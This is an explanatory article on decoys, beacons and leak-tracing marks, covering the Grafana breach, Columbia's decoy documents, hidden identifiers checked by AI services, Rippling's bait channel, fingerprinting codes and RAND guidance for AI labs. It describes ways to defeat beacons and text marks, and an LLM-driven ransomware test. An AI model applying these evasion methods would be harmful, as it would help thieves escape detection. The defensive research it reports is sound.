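A year later, attackers wanted Grafana's code. They got in through TanStack, a family of free JavaScript packages that programmers download from npm, a public registry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* explains that a group called TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into dozens of these packages. Grafana's build system automatically fetched a compromised package, which sent the attackers login tokens for GitHub.

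According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code first ran at 19:21 UTC on 11 May. The company detected it the same day and replaced the tokens it believed the attackers had taken, but it missed one. In an update on 19 May, Grafana Labs (2026) said that staff had wrongly judged one of the compromised workflows to be unaffected.

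The attackers made their first malicious change to Grafana's code at 07:21 on 14 May, exactly 60 hours after the initial theft. At 13:28 they began downloading the company's repositories, and they eventually copied all of them. The repositories included private code and internal business information, such as the names and email addresses of contacts. The attackers published a ransom demand on the evening of 15 May. Grafana's security team learned of it at 08:30 the next morning, 43 hours after the downloading began, and confirmed the breach nine hours later.

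Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's position that paying guarantees nothing and encourages more crime. It said the attackers had not reached customers' production systems or altered its codebase, though its own timeline shows that staff reversed malicious changes on 17 May. Mandiant, which Grafana hired to check its findings, reported no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that supply users' software.

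Some press reports credit a decoy with catching this attack. *Grafana Tells Extortionists to Get Lost After GitHub Token Breach Exposes Codebase* (2026), from the security vendor Secure.com, describes a faulty workflow, a forked repository, four further private repositories and an alert from one of thousands of canary tokens. The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* repeats a similar account from The Hacker News. These details match Grafana's statement about the April 2025 attack. Secure.com dated its article 18 May 2026, the day before Grafana attributed the new attack to TanStack. The writers probably mistook the older statement for an explanation of the new attack.

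Neither Grafana's update nor its later review mentions a decoy or explains how the company noticed the malicious code on 11 May, so whether a decoy fired that day is unknown. If one did, it did not alert the company to the later download, which Grafana discovered because of the ransom demand.

Decoy AWS keys were poorly suited to detecting that download. The attackers already had a working GitHub token, and copying a repository doesn't send a request to AWS. A decoy key in the copied files would have raised an alert only if the attackers had found it and tried it. Someone who steals model weights would also have little need to try a cloud key.

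A decoy that raises an alert when copied might have worked better. The attackers took everything, so they would also have taken a private repository that nobody had reason to open. An alert on 14 May would have come almost two days before Grafana learned of the demand. But backup programs and security scanners also copy whole collections of repositories, so the owner would have to exempt them in a way that a thief couldn't use.

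Grafana already knew about the original theft on 11 May, two and a half days before the attackers first changed its code, so an earlier alert wouldn't have helped much. It failed to work out which credentials the attackers had. In principle, a different decoy in each workflow could help with that, since an alert from the misjudged workflow's decoy would have shown that the workflow was compromised. But the absence of an alert wouldn't have shown that it was safe. After a theft of this kind, a company has to replace every credential the thief could have reached, including those stored beside decoys that nobody has tried.

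Grafana has since started requiring its repositories to use temporary GitHub credentials with narrow permissions. It had announced short-lived tokens after the 2025 attack, but a token it forgot to replace in 2026 still worked 60 hours after the theft. If that token had expired within a day, the attackers could not have used it on 14 May.

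## Decoy documents that report when they are opened

Someone who steals documents usually wants to read them, so a decoy document can alert its owner by sending a beacon when the thief opens it.

*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known system of this kind, from Columbia University. The system was designed to catch two kinds of insider: masqueraders, who use someone else's account, and traitors, who misuse their own.

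### What the Columbia system put in a document

The system was a website called the Decoy Document Distributor, or D3. Registered users downloaded decoys and placed them among their own files. D3 made the decoys by filling in templates for tax forms, receipts and similar papers with realistic names and addresses. Each document could raise an alert in several ways, so a thief who avoided one might still trigger another.

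The first was a beacon that contacted a server at Columbia, which then emailed the user who had downloaded the document. The second was a marker, a distinctive pattern of words in a part of the file that viewing programs ignore. Software on the user's computer could check for the marker whenever a program loaded a file, and a network sensor could check for it in unencrypted traffic leaving the organisation.

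The third was a bait login in the text itself, for a Gmail account, a university account or an online bank. A script regularly logged in to each Gmail account and read the internet addresses of the last five visitors. The system raised an alert if any address wasn't the script's own, or if the script could no longer log in, which probably meant a thief had changed the password.

A fixed pattern of words is a weak marker, because a thief who discovers it can search for it in every other file. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) instead hid an HMAC, a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute, in a section of a PDF that readers don't see. Monitoring software with the key can check whether a file is a decoy, but a thief sees only what look like random characters. These could still give the decoy away if no real document has any in the same place,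 so an owner might have to add random characters to the real documents too.

### What makes a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues list seven properties that a decoy should have, and Ben Salem adds shelf life.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Believable | A thief can't tell the decoy from a real document |
| Enticing | A thief wants to open it |
| Conspicuous | A thief finds it in few steps |
| Detectable | Contact with it raises an alert |
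| Variable | Knowing some decoys doesn't help a thief recognise others |
| Non-interfering | It doesn't hinder the owner's normal work |
| Differentiable | The owner can tell it from a real document |
| Shelf life | It stays effective for only a limited time |

A decoy is perfectly believable if someone given the decoy and a randomly chosen real document has only a 1/2 chance of picking the real one. Decoys are perfectly variable if the chance is still 1/2 after the person has studied any number of other known decoys. Conspicuousness is the product of the probabilities that an intruder takes each step towards the file. If half of intruders open the Documents folder, and 40% of those open the Tax folder inside it, 20% of intruders will see a decoy in Tax, while all of them will see one on the desktop.

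Differentiability and believability conflict, because the owner must always be able to tell a decoy from a real document, while a thief must be able only to guess. If the difference were visible in the document, the thief could use it too. The owner therefore has to rely on something only she knows, such as where she put the decoys. That may work against a stranger, but a traitor can know the files as well as she does. Bowen and colleagues say that hiding decoys from a skilled, highly privileged insider who expects them is an unsolved problem.

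A file called "passwords" on the desktop is enticing and conspicuous, but its owner sees it every day and may click on it by mistake. Detectability can also reduce believability, because a thief who inspects a file before opening it may find the beacon. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a tempting name may matter more than convincing contents, since the thief has to open the document to judge it, which sets off the alert. The bait logins still have to be convincing, because they work only if the thief tries one.

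### Tests with intruders

Bowen and colleagues needed intruders to test their decoys on. They first set up accounts with commonly guessed passwords, but the attackers who broke in only wanted to add the machines to networks of hijacked computers. The researchers then posted the machines' names and passwords on web forums and chat channels, in messages that seemed to come from a novice.

Each machine had three fictitious users, whose folders held 50 to 100 files of genuine personal data with the names changed. Decoys with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card" were among them. In the first week 20 people logged in, and almost all of them opened decoys among their first few files. Five set off an alarm. Three tried a bait Gmail login, one changed a bait account's password, and one tried a university login. There were also at least two attempts to copy decoys to another computer.

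The 25% detection rate is hard to interpret because an unknown share of the visitors were probably just curious and would never have used a stolen password. It also doesn't measure how well beacons work, since the researchers left them out because the machines had no programs that could display the documents. They called the beacons' value "self-evident".

Ben Salem and Stolfo, another member of the Columbia group, then studied masqueraders in more detail. Real cases were hard to obtain because, as they explain in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, very few organisations admit to such breaches. They therefore asked volunteers to play the intruder and search someone else's computer for information that could make them money. They first reported the decoy experiments in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011).

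The four experiments used 40, 30, 20 and 10 decoys on the computer. A sensor on the machine raised an alert when any program loaded a decoy into memory, whether to read, copy or compress it. According to Ben Salem, well-placed decoys exposed every masquerader within ten minutes, and more than 40% of them in the first minute.

The experiments used access alerts, so they didn't test beacons either. The volunteers also had reason to hurry and didn't have to fear arrest, so a cautious intruder might take longer to touch a decoy. A separate study found that legitimate users sometimes opened decoys by accident.

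Ben Salem combined the decoys with software that learned how each person searched their own files, on the assumption that people know roughly where their documents are, while a stranger has to look everywhere. The software compared each two-minute period of activity with the person's usual behaviour. It flagged every period of masquerader activity and 1.1% of the periods in which 18 legitimate users were working. Checking suspicious periods for contact with decoys reduced the false-positive rate to 0.77%.

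Someone who worked continuously for eight hours would produce 240 two-minute periods, and so about 2.7 false alarms a day without decoys and 1.8 with them. An organisation with thousands of employees would need much lower rates before it could investigate every alert. The rates also varied widely between users. Without decoys, 12 of the 18 users had no false alarms, but some users with little training data had rates of 11% to 15%, or roughly 26 to 36 a day.

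### What a beacon sends

The Columbia Word documents contained a link to an image on the researchers' server. When someone opened a document, Word fetched the image to display the page. Each link included a code unique to its document, so the request showed which decoy the person had opened. An owner who gives each recipient a copy with a different code can also tell whose copy was opened. The PDFs contacted the server using a small JavaScript program.

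A beacon can also work through the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. The owner puts a unique name under her own domain in the document. The thief's computer looks up the address by sending a query to a nearby name server, which passes it on until it reaches the owner's name server. The query serves as the signal, even if the computer never connects to the address.

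| | Web request | Name lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Address the owner sees | The reader's internet connection, or a proxy | Usually a name server run by the reader's employer or internet provider |
| Other information | The time, the document and often the reader's program and operating system | The time and the document |
| Repeated openings | Often visible | May be hidden, because name servers store recent answers |
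| Behind a strict firewall | Often blocked | More likely to get through |

Neither kind of address identifies a person. A whole office or household may share one, and internet providers reassign them, so the document's owner would need the provider's records for the exact time of the request. A thief can also connect through a commercial proxy, the anonymity network Tor or another victim's computer. A security scanner may open the document automatically, and the owner then gets the scanner's address. A thief who finds the link could also request it from an innocent person's machine. An address is a useful lead for investigators, but it would be reckless to accuse someone or attack a computer on that evidence alone.

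Bowen and colleagues did test whether their beacons worked, by sending documents to internet users who agreed to open them. Of 26 openings, 21 produced a signal. Nearly all the failures were due to the choice of program. Adobe's reader and Microsoft Word sent a signal in 21 of 22 tests, while Apple's Preview, Evince, Google Docs and OpenOffice sent none in four. (This counts four Word-document tests that the paper lists under Adobe, presumably by mistake.)

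Those four failures illustrate the main objection to beacons, which is that a thief can keep them from reporting. The thief can open the documents in a program that doesn't fetch images or run scripts, read them on a computer with no internet connection, or convert them to plain text. Newer versions of Word make this easier because they can open files from the internet in a protected mode that restricts what the files do. One command can convert thousands of documents at once, so the thief doesn't need to know which ones are decoys. Beacons in AI model files have the same weakness because they also depend on how the thief loads the file.

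### Identifiers that an AI service could check

A thief with thousands of documents may ask an AI service to find the valuable ones. The service typically extracts only the text, so a beacon doesn't go off. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose hiding an identifier in the text itself, where the service could look for it before passing the document to a model.

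The identifier is a keyed code, as in Ben Salem's PDFs, or a digital signature. With signatures, the AI company needs only one public key from each organisation and doesn't have to keep a list of marked files. Raz and colleagues tested four ways of hiding the identifier:

- replacing ordinary spaces with other space characters that look similar
- inserting characters that have no width and are therefore invisible
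- replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same
- generating new text in which the choice of words encodes the identifier.

The fourth method treats the identifier as a number between 0 and 1. At each step a small language model, GPT-2, assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Suppose it gives "report" 50%, "file" 30% and "note" 20%. The three words then take up the ranges 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1. If the number is 0.62, the program writes "file", then divides the range from 0.5 to 0.8 in the same way to choose the next word. Anyone with the same model and settings can recover the number from the words.

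An owner can add the first three kinds of mark to an existing document. For a generated decoy, the researchers recommend combining the word-choice code with invisible characters and Cyrillic letters. They processed 100 documents of each type in various ways and counted how often at least one identifier survived.

| What happened to the text | Marked existing document | Generated decoy |
|---|---|---|
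| Copying, pasting and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up of spaces and special characters | 100% | 99% |
| Removal of everything except basic English characters | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives a recovery rate of 100% for all methods in the first two rows, which is too high. The generated decoys reached 99%, and routine clean-up destroyed the altered spaces and the invisible characters every time. The marked documents survived clean-up only because of the Cyrillic letters. Adding more kinds of mark can also reduce recovery. When the researchers added altered spaces to the generated decoys, recovery in the third row fell from 97% to zero, because stripping out those spaces also damaged the text that carried the word-choice code.

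Raz and colleagues argue that rewriting every stolen file would be slow and might destroy details that the thief wants. Their results suggest that a thief could erase all four kinds of mark more quickly, without a language model, by removing the unusual characters and then the punctuation and capital letters. In a separate test, the second step destroyed the word-choice code in every document. The researchers didn't test the two steps together, but each destroys the marks that the other leaves intact. The method would ruin many passwords and much program code, but ordinary prose would remain readable.

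The researchers ran the four decoders on 100 unmarked documents with both types of identifier, 800 attempts in all, and got no false positives. A random match is so unlikely that an owner can ignore the possibility. But marks on real documents also raise an alert when an employee asks an AI service to summarise her own work. Such a document isn't a honeytoken, and an alert shows only that the text reached the service.

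The researchers also tested the identifiers against a ransomware program that relies on a language model to choose files and write its attack code. They put 288 files, two of them marked, on a virtual machine and routed the program's requests to the model through their own proxy, which checked for identifiers. In an undefended run, the program encrypted files and wrote a ransom note in about three minutes. The proxy detected the identifier after 63 seconds in a run with a marked existing document and after 113 seconds in a run with a generated decoy. Both times it blocked all further requests before the program had encrypted anything.

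Each condition was run once, so the test shows that the parts work together but gives little evidence of how often they would stop an attack. The program sent the text unchanged, and some decoys had names chosen to attract it, such as one suggesting that the file held the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet.

The experiment also did not test whether AI companies would take part, which is the largest practical obstacle. An organisation can check uploads with a proxy on its own network, but if a thief uploads the files from another network, only the AI company can check them. Raz and colleagues accept that their method detects nothing without a cooperating service or proxy, and they leave open how companies would exchange keys and report matches. Looking for altered characters takes less than a millisecond per request, but checking the word-choice code takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a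 graphics processor. A large service might not want to do that for every upload to help organisations that may not be its customers. Thieves could also switch to services that do not check uploads.

Thieves could avoid AI services by running a model themselves. The model in the ransomware experiment, GPT-OSS 20B, ran on the researchers' own equipment, and a thief could download it too. A rival AI laboratory that stole research notes could read them with its own models.

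### Beacons and the law

A beacon makes someone else's computer send information to the document's owner. The main US law on this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and intentionally causing unauthorised damage by knowingly sending code. It covers practically any computer connected to the internet and has no exception for a victim trying to identify a thief.

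It is unclear whether a simple beacon breaks this law. The owner could argue that the thief took the document and chose to open it, and that his computer sent only what it would send to any website. A prosecutor could answer that the owner designed the file to extract information from a machine she had no permission to use. The owner's defence is much weaker if the code searches the thief's disk, collects his files or lets her control his computer.

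Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, tried to settle the question with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have exempted beacons that return information about an intruder's location or identity. The exemption would have applied only if the code came from the defender's own computer and an unauthorised user had copied or removed it. The code could not destroy data, impair the essential operation of the intruder's computer or create a way into it.

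A more controversial part of the bill would have allowed some defenders to enter an attacker's network after notifying the FBI, which raised the danger that they would break into the wrong machine. Neither version of the bill got out of committee, so the exemption for beacons failed too. The proposal shows that its sponsors thought the law needed clarifying, but it doesn't establish that beacons are illegal without the exemption.

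In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove damage. A decoy that makes the thief's computer fetch an image clearly causes it to perform a function, but it is debatable whether an owner who receives only an internet address has sought access to data held on that computer. The Act has no defence for victims who investigate intruders. British data-protection law may also apply, since the address can count as personal data if the owner can realistically link it to someone.

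An owner usually can't know which country's law will apply until someone opens the document and the beacon reveals where it is. In the safest design, the document requests one image or looks up one domain name and collects nothing else. Identifiers hidden in text avoid much of this legal difficulty, because they run no code on the thief's computer and the AI company examines only what its customer chooses to upload.

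## Bait messages and marked copies that trace a leak to its source

A beacon can show that someone has opened a stolen document, but an organisation that suspects an employee of leaking also wants to know who receives the material. In early 2025, Rippling, an American company that sells payroll and personnel software, suspected an employee of spying for its competitor Deel and set a trap to find out whether the two were in contact.

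### Rippling's empty channel

In February 2025, Michael Roddan, a reporter at The Information, contacted Rippling while working on a story about Deel and sanctions on Russia. According to FindLaw, he had come across messages from Slack, Rippling's staff chat system. Rippling checked who had been searching Slack for related words and found Keith O'Brien, a payroll compliance manager in Dublin. In *Inside the Nasty Feud Between Deel and Rippling*, Roddan repeats the allegation that O'Brien searched for Roddan's name 15 times and for The Information 31 times.

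By Rippling's count, O'Brien had also searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months. The results covered customers who were thinking of leaving Deel, the prices Rippling planned to offer them and its training material for sales staff. According to Rippling's court complaint, quoted in The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole*, the unusual activity began in November 2024, and O'Brien viewed channels about competing with Deel more than 450 times. None of this related to payroll. The logs were good evidence that O'Brien was collecting information about Deel, but they didn't show that he was giving it to anyone there.

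Rippling's general counsel then sent Deel a legal letter that mentioned a new Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that it held messages Deel would want to see. The channel was empty. The letter went to Deel's outside lawyers, its chief financial officer, and Spiros Komis of its legal department. Only they and Rippling's investigators knew about the letter or the channel, according to The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Corporate espionage is a “growth hack”*, which draws on the complaint. Rippling alleges that O'Brien searched for the channel and opened it within hours.

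On 14 March, Rippling used a court order to try to seize O'Brien's phone. Three days later, it sued Deel in a federal court in California, alleging racketeering and theft of trade secrets (Bloomberg Law, *Rippling Sues HR Software Rival Deel for Trade Secret Theft*, 2025). At the start of April, O'Brien gave an Irish court a sworn statement that Deel had paid him for confidential information about Rippling (Fortune, 2025). He named Alex Bouaziz, Deel's co-founder and chief executive, as directly involved.

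### What the search showed

The trap worked because so few people knew the channel's name. Suppose Rippling had thought it equally likely that O'Brien did or didn't have a contact at Deel. If he had one, suppose there was a 50% chance that he would look for the channel that day. If he had none, suppose there was still a 2% chance that he would find it by accident or hear about it from an investigator. His search would then raise the probability that he had a contact from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02), or about 96%. If half the office had known about the channel, and the 2% had therefore been 25%, the same search would have raised the probability only to 67%.

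Rippling slightly overstated the evidence when it claimed in its complaint that the search proved "beyond any doubt" that Deel's leaders, or someone acting for them, had passed on the name. A recipient could have forwarded the letter to colleagues for ordinary reasons, and one of them could have told O'Brien without the leaders' knowledge. The search was evidence that information had passed from Deel to O'Brien, but the alleged theft went the other way. Rippling needed other evidence, such as O'Brien's statement, to show what he had sent to Deel.

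Still, evidence of the route a leak took can matter a great deal in court, because proof that an employee took something doesn't establish that a competitor received it. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a trade-secret suit by the AI company xAI against its competitor OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees.

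### Deel's response and the state of the case

Deel denies Rippling's claims and calls the suit "unfounded" on its website. In its counterclaims, Deel alleged that O'Brien was really a whistleblower who had raised concerns about Rippling's business practices, and that Rippling had pressured him to tell a false story. Rippling denies this. Deel has also accused a Rippling employee of impersonating a customer. Deel points out that another court dismissed a racketeering case against it, but TechCrunch's *Deel scores a lawsuit win, but not against Rippling* notes that the two cases involve different actions and circumstances.

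Judge Charles Breyer let Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims proceed in February 2026, finding its allegations sufficient (Bloomberg Government, *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel*, 2026). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

In July, Deel asked Breyer to block O'Brien's testimony because O'Brien had refused to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests, partly by invoking his right not to incriminate himself. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Breyer rejected the request on 25 September. Breyer said Deel had avoided efforts to settle the dispute and had refused an assurance from O'Brien's lawyer that O'Brien would stop invoking the right. He also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration and dismissed its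 claims about a web address, deal.com, that allegedly redirected visitors to Rippling. Deel can revise and refile the dismissed claims and can already pursue some of its 32 false-advertising claims. The case continues, and none of these rulings decides whether Deel paid O'Brien to spy.

If O'Brien's account proves unreliable, the record of his search will matter more, because he made the search before he confessed. Deel could still challenge that record, since it comes from Rippling's own systems.

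Rippling might have learned more by giving each recipient a different channel name. O'Brien's search would then have shown which of the three letters the name came from. But people who receive the same legal letter are likely to discuss it, and they might have noticed the difference.

### Marked copies and how recipients can defeat them

A marked copy also lets the owner trace a leak to a recipient, but its contents can be entirely genuine. Suppose a memo has ten places where either of two wordings would do, such as "about" or "roughly". The owner counts the first wording as 0 and the second as 1, so the wording of each copy encodes a string of ten digits. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such strings, and the owner gives each recipient a different one. If the memo appears in public, the owner reads the digits from its wording and looks up the recipient. The marks survive if someone photographs or retypes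 the memo.

A short extract reveals less. If it contains only four of the ten places, it narrows 1,024 recipients to 64. Even a complete copy identifies only the recipient, who may have left it on a printer or had it stolen.

Two recipients can find many of the marks by comparing their copies. Suppose recipient 3 has the string 0000000011 and recipient 12 has 0000001100, so their copies differ in the last four places. If they choose the second wording in all four, the result is 0000001111, which belongs to recipient 15, who had nothing to do with the leak. If they delete the four phrases instead, the owner has only six marks left, and those match 16 recipients.

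The colluders can't see the first six marks, because their copies agree there. Mathematicians who study this problem usually assume that colluders can change only the places where their copies differ. *The Blob* (2020) calls this the marking assumption. Under this assumption, an owner can design strings that identify at least one colluder, with a small risk of error.

### Codes that still work when recipients collude

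Dan Boneh and James Shaw, two computer scientists, published the first fairly practical design in the 1990s. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example for four recipients:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

The owner scatters the nine places through the document in a secret order, so recipients can't tell which block a place belongs to. In practice the blocks have to be much longer. Suppose each has 100 places, and recipients 2 and 4 compare copies. They find 200 differences, all the places in blocks 2 and 3, and choose one of the two wordings at random for each. The leaked copy will have no 1s in block 1 and about 50 in each of blocks 2 and 3.

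The owner can now work out who took part. Everyone except recipient 2 has the same digits in block 1 as in block 2, so a group without him couldn't have told the two blocks apart and would have treated them alike. The jump from 0 to about 50 therefore points to him. Only recipient 4's copy could have supplied the roughly 50 zeros in block 3. Recipient 3 is not implicated, because blocks 2 and 3 look similar. With blocks of only three places, chance differences would be large enough to incriminate the wrong person.

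No code of this kind can rule out false accusations completely. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) credits Boneh and Shaw with the proof. In the case of three recipients, a leaked copy could have, at every place, the wording found in at least two of their three copies. Any two of the recipients could have made it together, because at every place at least one of them had the right wording. No recipient belongs to all three pairs, so the owner can't be certain that any particular one is guilty.

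Boneh and Shaw's codes are also very long. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), their length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so doubling the colluders makes the code 16 times longer. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos found a code whose length grows with the square, so doubling the colluders makes it only four times longer, and he proved that no code's length can grow more slowly than that.

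In Tardos's method, the owner secretly decides how common the second wording will be at each place, then assigns it to recipients at random at that rate. When a copy leaks, the owner scores every recipient. Suppose 10% of recipients had the second wording at some place, and the leaked copy has it too. In a later version of the scoring, each recipient with that wording gains 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient scores 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 on average. Over many places, innocent recipients' scores stay fairly close to zero, while at least one colluder's score should rise well above the rest, because the leaked wording had to come from the colluders' copies.

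*The Blob* gives the number of places needed as roughly (π²/2) × c² × ln(n/p), where c is the number of colluders, n is the number of recipients and p is the chance of a false accusation. If 100 researchers receive a document and the owner accepts a 0.1% chance of a false accusation, ln(n/p) is about 11.5, so two colluders require about 4.93 × 4 × 11.5, or 227 places. The table compares this with Tardos's original length, 100 × c² × ln(n/p), as given in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010).

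| Colluders | Tardos's original code | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,605 places | 227 places |
| 5 | 28,782 places | 1,420 places |
| 10 | 115,129 places | 5,681 places |

Most of the improvement came from better analysis and scoring of the same basic code. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues had already found in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about a fifth as long as the original is typically enough.

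Seven places where the wording varies would be enough to distinguish 100 researchers if nobody colluded. Protecting against two colluders takes about 30 times as many. In a 4,000-word document, the owner would need an alternative wording about every 18 words, which is hard but perhaps possible. Five colluders would require one every three words, and few documents could fit that many without sounding strange.

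The colluders may also damage marks they can't see. *The Blob* notes that if they erase a fraction ε of the places where their copies agree, the code has to be 1/(1 − ε)² times as long. If they erased half, a code for two colluders would need about 910 places instead of 227.

### Marks and bait in AI research

An AI laboratory's most valuable knowledge is often in documents and code that could be marked to trace leaks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Model weights can stay on a few secured servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen.

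The RAND report sets out five security levels, each of which includes the measures below it. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored hackers. Among the measures specific to insights, both decoys and marked copies appear at level 4:

- "Canary traps" are slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents. If one appears outside the organisation, it helps to show which person or group leaked it.
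- "Data access fingerprinting" gives each user's or team's copy of critical data a unique marker.

Level 3 includes watermarks on documents, but the report doesn't specify there that each recipient's watermark should be different.

Traps for identifying leakers come one level above the measures against insiders, which is a little odd. A laboratory mainly worried about its own staff could reasonably adopt the traps sooner, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their levels as a rough guide, not a checklist. They based the levels on the judgment of 20 experts and a literature review, not on tests of how many leaks each measure catches.

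How well marks and bait would work depends on the material:

| Material | Possible bait | Possible mark | What removes the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A repository that nobody uses | The names of variables or the order of independent lines | Automatic reformatting and renaming |
| Experiment logs | A run that never took place | The last digit of each measurement | Rounding |
| Training recipes | A false recipe in a restricted folder | Settings that barely affect the result | Tuning the settings again |
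| Design notes | An invented project name | The choice between two wordings | Paraphrasing |

Experiment logs have the most room for marks. A log with 2,000 measurements could hold the 1,420 marks needed against five colluders, as long as nobody relies on the last digit. Shared code is much less suitable. Programmers combine their work with software that compares versions line by line, so two engineers with differently marked copies would see the differences. The owner could instead mark only the copies that are exported or sent to another company, but a thief who copied the shared version would then get an unmarked one. An unused repository would be a better trap for shared code, and might have exposed the copying of Grafana's code sooner.

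A training recipe lists the steps and settings used to train a model, and a competitor who follows a stolen one in private may never reveal its mark. (Some marks in training data do surface in a trained model's answers.)

Giving each team its own marked copy would make daily work easier, since teammates could share documents without noticing any differences. Eight teams would need only three marked places if nobody colluded. However, a leaked copy would identify the team but not the person.

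### Ideas retold in other words

Marked wording can't trace a leak if the leaker explains the idea in his own words. Someone who tells a friend at a competitor that a certain change to the training data worked well has revealed the main result without repeating a sentence of the document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important insights are also the easiest to pass on. For example, they think the attention mechanism behind most modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

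Arbitrary details survive retelling better than exact wording does. O'Brien could have heard about the channel in a phone call, but he still needed its name to search for it. A laboratory could mention an invented project name in one restricted note and watch its internal search logs for that name. If someone without access to the note searched for it, the laboratory would know that the note's contents had spread, even if only by word of mouth. This method would miss a leak to a competitor who had nobody inside the laboratory to search for the name.

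False details also help distinguish copying from independent discovery. Two laboratories may develop the same useful technique separately, so a competitor's use of it is weak evidence of theft. They are much less likely to invent the same meaningless setting, so its appearance in a competitor's work is stronger evidence of copying.

### Costs to colleagues

A false training recipe can mislead the laboratory's own researchers. If the laboratory plants 50 false notes, and each has a 1% chance per year of convincing a colleague who doesn't know about the trap, the chance that at least one does is about 40% a year. A single mistake could waste an expensive training run. The laboratory can reduce this risk by altering only details that don't affect results, or by keeping a private list of the false notes. But it may need experiments to learn which details are harmless, and a thief who obtained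 the list would know which notes to ignore.

Internal AI tools add to the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access may reveal restricted information to staff who shouldn't see it. An assistant could also repeat a false recipe without mentioning its folder, and the folder might have been the researcher's only clue that the recipe was a decoy. If the assistant reproduced marked wording from one employee's copy and someone else leaked it, the marks would point to the first employee.

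Bait can also damage trust. Researchers who know that some internal results are false have to spend time checking work they would otherwise have relied on. The experts RAND consulted mostly accepted that some security measures are useful but harm collaboration and workplace culture. They disagreed sharply about whether the protection was worth the harm. Rippling's trap largely avoided this problem because the false lead went to people outside the company, and Rippling's own staff had no reason to open the empty channel.

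A marked copy identifies a whistleblower as readily as a spy. If an employee gives a regulator a document about a dangerous product and the regulator publishes it, the employer can use the marks to identify the employee. RAND's level 2 includes protection for staff who report security concerns. A laboratory that marks its documents would need to make that protection credible, or employees who know about the marks may not report a serious problem.

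## What attackers do when they expect traps

The intruder at Berkeley and Grafana's first attacker both seem to have triggered traps they didn't expect. As decoys become more common, more thieves will look out for them. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, has studied how expecting decoys changes what attackers do. Her main experiments used decoy machines placed among real ones on a network, so the results apply only partly to decoy files and keys.

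### One team, four visits

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a first experiment with three professional red teamers, who are paid to attack organisations' networks and find weaknesses. They attacked a working research network four times, roughly six months apart, and explained their thinking aloud.

On the first visit, the team didn't know about the decoys. It concentrated on the machines that looked most vulnerable, which ran Windows XP. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network but received 83% of the team's exploits (attempts to break in through a software flaw). When these failed, the team blamed its typing or its tools.

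Before the second visit, the researchers told the team that the network contained decoys. The team became more cautious and switched to Windows 7 machines, but this didn't help, because there were Windows 7 decoys too. On the third visit, the researchers said there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a long time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never worked out that all the machines were real.

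Before the fourth visit, the researchers gave the team the decoy product's user guide and marketing material, which showed the team what triggered an alert. The team stayed undetected, but only by using slower, older methods and sending no traffic of its own on the network. Ferguson-Walter doesn't say how much longer these methods took.

The team therefore gained a lot from knowing how the decoys raised alerts and very little from knowing that they existed. But there was only one team, it learned from each visit, and there was no comparison group.

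### The Tularosa study

For the next, much larger experiment, researchers recruited 139 red teamers, who had worked in computer security for about eight years on average. Each spent a day alone attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Their task was to learn as much as possible about the network without endangering later operations. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment's design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results.

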